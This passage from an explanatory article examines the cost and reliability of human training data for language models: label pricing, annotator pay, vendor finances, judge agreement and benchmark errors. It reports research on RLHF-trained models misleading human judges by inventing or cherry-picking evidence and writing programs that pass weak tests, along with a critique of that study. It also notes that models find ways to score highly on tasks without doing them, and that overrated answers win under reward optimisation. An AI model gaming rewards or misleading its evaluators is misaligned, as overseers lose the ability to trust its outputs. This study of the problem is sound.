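New facts are a clearer case because the model can't have learned them already. In 2024, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one question about each of 100 news events that happened after its training data ended. The model then answered 65% of those questions correctly, which mostly tests memory. It correctly answered 37% of new questions that required combining the event with another fact, such as "Who is the father of the singer of Spotify's most streamed song of 2023?" A copy first trained on 2,700 other questions, a third of which needed several steps and none of which concerned the new events, reached 55%. When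 the researchers put the relevant event in the prompt instead of training on it, that copy reached 71%.

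## What a label costs

Ten thousand labels can cost less than $30,000 or nearly $7 million, depending on who makes them and how long each one takes. The annotator's wage is only part of the price. A developer may want a second opinion on each item, the company that recruits and manages the annotators takes a share, and some of the work turns out to be unusable. One usable label therefore costs

$$C=\frac{w\,h\,k\,m}{a}$$

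Here $w$ is hourly pay, $h$ is the hours each judgment takes and $k$ is the number of judgments per item. The markup $m$ is the vendor's price divided by what it pays its annotators, and $a$ is the share of items the developer accepts. The formula assumes the developer also pays for rejected items.

Suppose an annotator who earns $20 an hour takes five minutes over a comparison and nobody repeats the judgment. The vendor charges 1.5 times what it pays, and the developer accepts 90% of the results. In dollars, each usable comparison costs

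$$\frac{20\times\frac{5}{60}\times 1\times 1.5}{0.9}\approx 2.78$$

Now suppose a physician on $180 an hour spends an hour deciding whether an answer to a difficult medical question is safe. A second physician does the same independently, the markup stays at 1.5, and the developer accepts 80% of the items:

$$\frac{180\times 1\times 2\times 1.5}{0.8}=675$$

Ten thousand of the comparisons would cost about $28,000, and ten thousand of the physicians' labels would cost $6.75 million, or 243 times as much. Higher pay accounts for a factor of 9, longer judgments for 12, the second opinion for 2 and the lower acceptance rate for 1.125. The longer judgments therefore add more to the cost than the higher pay does. Cutting the time per judgment by half, to 30 minutes, would save as much as halving the physicians' rate of pay.

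With the same inputs, ten thousand usable comparisons take about 930 hours of labor, which 23 people could finish in a week of full-time work. The physicians' labels take 25,000 hours, so a developer would need more than 200 physicians who could each spare 20 hours a week to finish in six weeks.

Improvement gets more expensive as a model gets better. Raghavendra and colleagues' results implied that halving a model's remaining errors in school maths would take about 27,000 more demonstrations, which would cost $75,000 at the first price and $18 million at the second.

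### Hourly pay

*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, draws on the public listings of companies that hire annotators. It gives the median hourly rate each company advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026. The table shows the companies with the highest and lowest medians in four fields.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Companies compared |
|---|---|---|---|
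| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

These are advertised rates, so they don't show what annotators earned or how many hours anyone bought at each price. Some of the gaps arise because companies hire in different countries, but large ones remain among jobs open to US residents. For a typical kind of work, the best-paying company advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In maths and science, the overall median was $90 and most of the companies listed were fairly close to it, though Invisible advertised $37.

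The $180 rate in the physician example is therefore at the top of the range for medicine. At Invisible's $37 rate, the same label would cost about $139 instead of $675. But listings in the same field can require very different qualifications, so the cheaper label may not be equivalent.

Rates for the rarest specialists are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. If two attorneys, each paid $400 an hour, did the physicians' job, each usable label would cost $1,500.

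Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, once advertised for a legal expert fluent in Chinese and English at $70 to $80 an hour. According to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese feature on the company, applicants needed an advanced law degree, native-level Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China, and had to work at least 20 hours a week for about two months. They also had to pass two interviews with an AI system and a paid trial.

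The same feature also retells a *Forbes* report from the lower-paid end of the market, about a project involving Meta's short videos. The project's chat group once had more than 5,000 members. When the project ended suddenly in November 2025, some contractors who had earned $21 an hour were invited to another project at $16. Mercor disputed the reporting, and its chief executive later said the company had told recruits the project was temporary. The five-minute comparison would cost $2.22 at $16 an hour and $2.92 at $21.

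### From an hour of work to a usable label

Hourly pay is the easiest part of a label's price to find out, but the time a label takes and the number of people who work on it depend on the process. 周 explains that on some Mercor projects, a writer creates a task with a prompt, any necessary files and the criteria for scoring an answer. A reviewer then approves it, comments on it or sends it back for editing. The reviewer's time adds to the cost of that one item. Each return for editing adds more hours, and each discarded task lowers the acceptance rate.

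Realistic tasks take many hours to make. For APEX-SWE, a software engineering test that Mercor built with the AI company Cognition, engineers made tasks in which a model has to find and repair a fault. For one task, an engineer wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hid 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them. The engineer also set up chat records, monitoring tools and a working software environment, and supplied a reference repair.

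Developers usually buy labels in bulk. Lambert describes a smaller contract as one worth about $500,000, with preference comparisons delivered weekly over six weeks. He doesn't say how many comparisons that would buy. At the two prices worked out above, it would buy 180,000 five-minute comparisons or 740 physicians' labels. By Anthropic's 2022 formula, spending another $500,000 to double the number of comparisons would make a reward model about one percentage point more accurate.

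If a team discarded the first two of six equal batches while it was still adjusting the instructions, each remaining five-minute comparison would cost $4.17, 50% more than if it had kept all six. The formula omits other costs. The developer needs its training and testing systems ready before the first batch arrives, because data that doesn't fit into them can become outdated while engineers adapt the systems. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a finished model.

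Even teams with enough money can't always book annotators, because vendors can organise only so many and favour large orders and well-known customers. Customers have to book maths and coding work weeks ahead. Lambert also reports that some vendors failed to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many new teams avoid these problems by using AI feedback, which is far cheaper per judgment.

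### Tasks and simulated software

Developers also buy tasks for reinforcement learning. A task combines an instruction with a *grader*, usually automatic, that scores the model's attempts. The model works in an *environment*, which can be a folder of code, a spreadsheet program or a copy of a shopping website.

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Several put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. If an expert earns $100 an hour and is billed at 1.5 times that rate, $200 pays for 80 minutes of work and $2,000 for about 13 hours.

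Simulated software costs extra. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks. If it supports 300, the $300,000 copy adds about $1,000 to the cost of each task, and the $20,000 copy adds about $67. Coding environments often hold just one task, since preparing a folder of code is relatively cheap.

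Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a licence that lets the seller supply other developers. One founder said contracts often reach seven figures a quarter, while a researcher at a newer AI company had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

A developer might still prefer the expensive tasks, because training on a task costs money whether or not the task is sound. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in compute per task. Suppose 60% of tasks priced at $200 each are sound, compared with 95% of tasks priced at $1,000 each. With compute included, each sound task costs about $4,300 at the lower price and $3,600 at the higher one.

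Making sure a task is sound takes work. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the task, and one founder said that ruling these out takes many rounds of revision. A model also learns nothing from a task if it never succeeds, so buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model fails every time, a second annotator may have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to check that it is possible. The extra hours and judgments raise the price of each item.

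### Vendors and their customers in late 2026

Much of the detailed public information about Mercor's finances comes from company documents obtained by The Information, a technology news site. *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor told potential investors that its biggest customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

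Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its contractors. The contractors' share is about two-thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. A customer therefore pays about $1.50 for every dollar that reaches a contractor, which is the markup in the two worked examples. In *Mercor*, the investment research firm Sacra puts the contractors' share at 60% to 70%, which gives a markup between about 1.4 and 1.7.

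Mercor's gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecasts 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost, a 56% margin would mean that clients paid about 2.3 times what contractors received, and the physicians' label would cost more than $1,000. But Mercor reportedly expects the improvement to come from growth and a different mix of business, so the forecast doesn't necessarily mean more expensive labels.

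According to 周, Mercor said in May 2026 that it was paying more than $14 million a week to over 30,000 active contractors. This fits the leaked accounts fairly well, since two-thirds of $614 million spread over 26 weeks is $15.7 million a week. The average is about $470 per contractor per week, or five or six hours' work at $85 an hour, which Sacra gives as a lower bound on average pay. This suggests that most contractors work part-time. Mercor advertises a network of more than five million experts, but well under 1% of them were active in a given week.

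Relying on a few large customers is risky for Mercor. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Developers can also do more of the work themselves, which avoids paying the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing".

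Mercor's answer is to sell to other businesses. According to 周, The Information obtained fundraising documents that forecast nearly $69 billion in revenue by 2030, with less than a third coming from foundation model companies. The figures come from a pitch to investors, and reaching them would require revenue to grow more than thirtyfold from its June 2026 rate.

Brendan Foody, who co-founded Mercor and runs it, announced on 10 November 2026 that the company was raising $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor has not disclosed how much (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Later that month, The Information reported that Mercor was looking for customers among Chinese model developers (*Mercor Plans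 Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

Revenue was still rising quickly. Riley cites Foody's statement that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, and Sacra estimates $3 billion by the end of October. Annualised figures extrapolate a full year's revenue from a short recent period, so they show the current pace of sales but are weak evidence of whether customers will keep buying at that rate.

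### Human data against compute

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that spending on human data has overtaken spending on compute. They added up estimates of 2024 revenue for major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the combined reported compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

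The compute figure covers only each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang state that it excludes the cost of building data centers and the research before the run. A final run is a small part of what developers spend on compute. Before it, they test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

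These shares reverse the result. If final runs made up 9.6% of compute spending across the industry, human data would cost 3.1 × 0.096, or about 0.3 times as much as all research and development compute. With MiniMax's share, the ratio would be 0.7. Human data would cost more than compute only if final runs took more than 32% of the compute budget. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates are rough, but a simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Scale AI's revenue from all its customers that year was about $870 million, less than a fifth of that.

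The labelling total leaves out annotators whom developers employed directly, which makes it too low. It also includes other purchases by the vendors' customers, such as data for evaluations or for models that were never released, which makes it too high for a comparison with final runs. The total may count some money twice, since Mercor once supplied more than a thousand engineers to model developers through Scale AI, according to 周.

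Zhu and Kang's growth figure is harder to accept. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, largely because of Mercor, while compute costs rose 1.3-fold. But Sacra puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024. A company that size could hardly have driven an 88-fold rise in a total that included Scale AI's $870 million. Perhaps the figure averages the companies' growth rates, which would give a small company as much weight as a large one.

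Zhu and Kang also examine two models whose developers published compute costs and dataset sizes. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 samples for reinforcement learning. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used $360 of compute and 600 samples. The developers did not report what the data cost, so Zhu and Kang assumed $100 per sample. At that price, the data would have cost $14 million for MiniMax-M1, 28 times as much as the compute, and $60,000 for SkyRL-SQL, 167 times as much. They note that even if their assumed price were ten times too high, the data would still have cost more than the compute.

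That is true, but the price could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. MiniMax-M1's compute comes to $3.57 per sample, so at $2.78 each the data would cost less than the compute. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that their $100 price assumes a person labels the sample, and that developers can get samples from another model instead. Existing problems with known answers, like many of those behind *DAPO*, may also need little new human work. SkyRL-SQL is a stronger case, since its break-even price is only 60 cents. But it is a very small project, and both examples count the compute for reinforcement learning but not the cost of the model that training started from.

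Leading developers now spend far more compute on each task. Mechanize estimates that training on a task takes $2,400 of compute. The task itself usually costs $200 to $2,000, or 8% to 83% of that amount. The gap in total spending is wider. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. They conclude that spending on compute will still far exceed spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

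Environments are only one kind of human data, so this doesn't settle the whole dispute, but Mercor's growth since then doesn't change the comparison much. Even Sacra's estimate of $3 billion a year across all of Mercor's customers is about 16% of OpenAI's projected compute spending. The table shows how much the answer depends on what is compared.

| Human data | Compute | Data cost ÷ compute cost |
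|---|---|---|
| Labelling companies' 2024 revenue | Final runs of leading 2024 models | 3.1 |
| The same revenue | All research and development, if final runs are 9.6% of it | 0.3 |
| SkyRL-SQL, at an assumed $100 per sample | Its reinforcement learning | 167 |
| MiniMax-M1, at an assumed $100 per sample | Its reinforcement learning | 28 |
| The same MiniMax-M1 data | MiniMax's research and development over a year | 0.1 |
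| One reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000 | Training on that task | 0.08 to 0.83 |
| More than $1 billion of environments (Anthropic, discussed) | OpenAI's research and development in 2026 | about 0.05 |

The two MiniMax rows assume the same $14 million data cost. The ratio falls from 28 to 0.1 because the compute figure rises from $500,000 to the $141 million MiniMax spent on research and development in a year. The lower ratio is somewhat unfair to Zhu and Kang, since MiniMax presumably also bought data for other models that year.

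The right denominator depends on the question. A company that already knows how to build a model and wants to reproduce it should compare the cost of the model's data with the cost of its final training run. The human data could well cost more, especially for a small model. Understanding how a leading developer divides its research budget requires comparing its total spending on human data with its total spending on research and development compute. By that measure, compute costs much more. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 divides a broad measure of data spending by a narrow measure of compute.

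Human data can hold back progress even when it takes up a small part of the budget. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, because much of the compute is wasted without good tasks to train on. Several of their interviewees worried less about price than about getting enough work of the necessary quality. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard", but managing them and checking their work is.

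## Why reliable judges are hard to find

Half the cost of the $675 medical label in the earlier example came from asking a second physician the same question. Developers pay for second opinions because an hour of a qualified person's time doesn't always produce a correct judgment. Judges disagree with each other, miss mistakes in long or technical answers, and sometimes hand the work to a chatbot, and developers also lose good judges when they leave.

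### How often judges agree

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items to which two judges give the same label. It can mislead, because two people who ignored the items and labelled at random would still agree some of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

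Suppose two physicians each judge whether 100 medical answers are safe. Both call 80 answers safe, and both call 5 unsafe. Another 5 look unsafe only to the first physician, and 10 only to the second. They agree on 85 answers. But the first calls 90% of the answers safe and the second 85%, so chance alone would produce agreement on $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.78$ of them, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.32$$

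The low value reflects a real problem. Of the 20 answers that at least one physician considered unsafe, the physicians agreed on only 5. A developer who wants to teach a model what an unsafe answer looks like has far fewer reliable examples than 85% agreement suggests.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.45. More experienced judges can have higher raw agreement. For *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, computer science graduate students with experience of similar work agreed on about 84% of a sample of 50 items. The corresponding kappa depends on how common the flaws were. It would be 0.68 if each judge found a flaw in half the items, but only 0.11 if each found one in a tenth of them.

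People can also disagree about things that sound easy to judge. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers rated survey answers on five-point scales. The paper measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement. Alpha was 0.72 for how likely a language model was to have written the answer, but 0.47 for how detailed the answer was, which Xu and Malkin had considered a more objective question.

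Kappa doesn't work for demonstrations, because annotators write separate answers instead of labelling the same item. The usual substitute is to have a second person check each answer. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual recall, 44 annotators wrote questions and answers, and someone not involved in writing each item checked it. A later audit of 481 questions found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly from ambiguous wording. So it is possible to buy very reliable human labels, at least when checkers can look up the answer, as the *ListQA* checkers could in a Wikipedia table.

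Judges can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. One may prefer a short answer and another a warmer one. A rough test is to give them more time and the same evidence. If they then independently agree, someone had probably made an error. If they still differ, the cause is more likely to be taste or vague instructions. Letting them discuss it is less informative. Two researchers on Xu and Malkin's study sorted survey answers by theme with only moderate agreement, then discussed the conflicts and reached 100%, which may reflect compromise as much as correction.

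Majority voting reduces errors, but it also hides differences in taste. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. But suppose 30% of people prefer concise answers. With one annotator per comparison, the concise answer wins 30% of the time. With three annotators voting, it wins 22% of the time, and with larger panels it almost never wins. Voting also increases errors when most judges make the same mistake. If each judge has a 60% chance of approving a wrong answer, a panel of three will approve it 65% of the time.

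### Mistakes that judges miss

Convincing wrong answers are common in evaluation work. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who trusted fluent, well-structured answers. They filled in gaps in the answers, smoothed over contradictions and accepted speculation as elaboration. They also tended to skim for keywords instead of checking the reasoning.

These habits are hard to prevent with better instructions. Of the biases Lambert lists in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a preference for length or certain formatting is relatively easy to detect and correct in training. Flattery is harder, because the judges themselves are susceptible to it and few developers think to cover it in their instructions. One idea, prompted by a question from the researcher John Schulman, is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. But this makes it difficult to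 collect judgments on long conversations, where someone has to keep replying to the model.

If judges reward answers that merely look right, training on their approval could teach a model to produce more such answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this by training small models with reinforcement learning to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and having people judge the output from before and after training.

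Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, did the reading task. They saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

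| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 percentage points |

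After the models were trained, judges' approval of their answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In the first reading experiment, judges were less accurate than chance when they assessed the trained model. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence and argued consistently for false conclusions. Their programs became harder to read but still passed the few simple tests that judges tended to write. Adding judges would have made the problem worse, because if each approved 70.2% of wrong answers and erred independently, a majority vote of three would have approved 79%.

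Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They went through the code and found that the reading model could rarely have learned to answer correctly, because during training it received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. In 86 to 88% of cases, that was too little to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

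Chandna and colleagues reran the second reading experiment with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They had the computing budget for only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human judging. Wen told them the stories were cut deliberately, since human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to rely on.

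The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence that the judges were unreliable, since they got 31 to 43% of their judgments wrong before any reinforcement learning, even though they were paid extra for accuracy. Because of the design flaw, the reward model couldn't see the story, which put it in much the same position as an annotator who has no time to read it. In both cases, the model being trained can gain more from sounding right than from being right.

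### Errors in questions written by experts

Experts with more time and higher rewards still make many mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions for testing language models. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then examined the submissions in two rounds. A developer would need much the same people to write expert tasks for training.

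*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several language models attempted each question as a further check. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and couldn't determine whether the other 689 were sound. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, so the share of wrong answers is smaller than these totals might suggest.

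The mistakes were often subtle. In speculative decoding, a fast model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the second model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. This was wrong because the question was about the theory, in which the answer is exactly 100%.

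On items where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the question or the answer, models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher than on the original versions. GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. The original answer key evidently marked many correct answers wrong, and a model trained on it would have learned to avoid those answers.

Among the maths and biology questions that didn't pass at once, 37 to 38% had answers that were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers couldn't verify most of the answers either way. Experts also disagree about how many errors there are. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. Scale AI ran its own check and estimated the error rate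 at 18%.

Part of the explanation is that, according to The Decoder, experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Another part is that the organisers sent a question on for review only if leading models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts got through. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter almost automatically, because even a model that solves it correctly won't match the answer key.

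Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers, and models solve 80% of the sound ones. A filter that removes the questions models solve keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then have to find about four times as many errors per hundred questions, without help from the strongest models.

Vendors of training data use the same filter. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Verge and *New York* magazine, describes contractors hired to write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. The harder these tasks become for models, the more carefully someone has to check that a failure isn't caused by a flaw in the task.

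The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version of the exam. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes it as a replacement for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the questions hide further progress.

### Annotators who use language models

Some of the labels that developers buy as human work come from chatbots. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models when asked to summarise a text. That estimate covers one task on one platform, and newer measurements show that the rate depends a lot on the platform.

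In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 Americans to take a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged participants as suspect if they copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Pay was the same on both platforms, and every participant had an approval rating above 98% from earlier work, so neither explains the gap. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

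Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, and answering a survey isn't the same as comparing two answers. But a buyer of labels might try the same countermeasures they tested. On Prolific, they suspected nobody of using AI after asking participants not to. Without the request, they had suspected only 4 of 50 people, so the difference could be luck. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use fell to about 28%, but 29% of participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% had apparently interfered with the software that recorded their typing.

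Speed is a poor sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes and everyone else took six, but the difference could be due to chance. A basic reading question worked better, as 67% of suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Any chatbot could have answered it, so the suspected users who got it wrong had probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention.

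In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some. The two most common signs were unusually fast work and an AI-like style. Nearly all of the 44 had expected the problem, but ten of them took no precautions, five of whom didn't know what to do. Six left the suspect answers in their data unmarked. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

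A developer that pays for human judgment and receives AI answers loses more than the fee. Xu and Malkin found that the suspected AI answers resembled each other more closely than the human ones did, and expressed noticeably different opinions. A company that buys human judgment to correct its model's habits may therefore get answers that reflect another model's habits.

Expert pay doesn't remove the temptation to use AI for the work. According to 凤凰网, a retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail, and the time allowed for each one fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her work and asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI. All the vendors strictly ban using AI this way, and employees describe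 filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle.

### Recruiting and keeping experts

Vendors advertise plenty of experts, and much of the evidence supports them. Scale AI reports having more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI's advertised experts include Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records. By August 2026, Mercor was paying its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A weak job market adds to the supply. The job site Handshake found in August 2025 that postings had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the workers.

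The supply of expert work is uneven, though. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 public tests of AI systems to the tasks that make up 923 American occupations. Only 208 of these occupations have a task with at least five test questions. The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and maths occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Coverage also varies within legal work, where the tests include much of what a lawyer does but almost nothing a court clerk does.

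This evidence about annotators is indirect, because Mercor counted tests rather than people. Mercor also acknowledges that its short list understates the coverage, and it has a commercial interest in finding gaps to fill. Vendors do recruit people from neglected fields, including chefs, private detectives and rental clerks, so some of the gaps probably reflect developers' spending choices more than a shortage of people.

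Language requirements narrow the choice further, because a judge may need both professional knowledge and fluency, as Mercor's Chinese-speaking legal expert did. If one applicant in 50 met the legal requirements and one in 20 met the language requirement, and the two were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would meet both. Local knowledge can matter even when the conversation is in English. One contractor in the Verge investigation, a writer identified as Katya, had to judge whether a chatbot had used the right tone with people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

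Even where experts are plentiful, somebody has to organise them and check their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company's earnings were limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the required standard. A researcher found it hard to hire people who could oversee the work, keep contractors motivated and make sure they weren't "just using LLMs". To write good tasks, experts also need to know how current models behave and where they fail.

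If 1,000 experts each write five tasks a week and each task takes two hours to review, the project needs 250 full-time reviewers, who should know the subject at least as well as the writers. Barber and Denain's interviewees might exaggerate the difficulty, since several run companies that charge for solving it. Even so, the errors in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that they have a point, because the project attracted experts easily but fell short in checking their work.

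Working conditions can then drive away the people a project most needs to keep. Katya enjoyed her first Mercor project, which involved writing model answers and the criteria for judging them, but the company paused it two days after she started and soon cancelled it. On the next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and contractors rushed to claim them before they ran out. A later project resembled the first but paid $8 an hour less for harder work in the same time. Nearly all of the more than 30 workers interviewed described the same pattern of rising demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. Mercor removed people who couldn't keep up and brought in new recruits.

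Monitoring can also distort the work it measures. Mercor's contractors use a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second, and they may lose pay for time it classifies as unproductive. Chris, a television writer, turned it off while reading instructions so that he would look faster, and worked unpaid when he exceeded the time limit. If many people do this, the records understate how long a careful judgment takes, and managers may set the next limit even lower. Vendors say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch people using AI. AI use is common enough on some platforms to make the second reason a serious one, but the retail specialist avoided detection by switching the program off.

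Mercor disputes some of this account. Several contractors on its cancelled Meta project said they had recently heard that the work would last until the end of the year. A company spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" without saying which details were wrong, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that Mercor told contractors the lower-paid replacement would offer "greater earning stability".

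A careful judge who takes longer than the limit is at more risk of removal than a careless one who finishes early, unless reviewers notice the difference in quality. Each replacement has to learn the instructions from the beginning, so a developer can keep paying expert rates for work by people who are new to the task. The workers' accounts don't show how many good annotators leave or how much label quality falls.

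## Why labels go out of date as the model changes

Training changes the answers a model gives, so a preference comparison can lose much of its value within weeks even if it is still correct. A developer who wants to keep improving the model then has to buy comparisons of its new answers.

### How training moves away from its labels

Suppose an SFT model's explanations of the moon landing range from plain to technical, and annotators nearly always prefer the plainer of two answers. A reward model trained on these choices learns that plainer is better, which holds for the answers the annotators saw. Reinforcement learning then makes plain answers more likely, and after enough updates the policy explains the landing in three-word sentences that leave out most of the facts. No annotator has judged answers like these, so the reward model extrapolates from the earlier labels, and its scores keep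 rising as the explanations get worse.

Training favours the answers that the reward model scores highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and overrating becomes a more common reason as the policy moves further from the answers that people judged.

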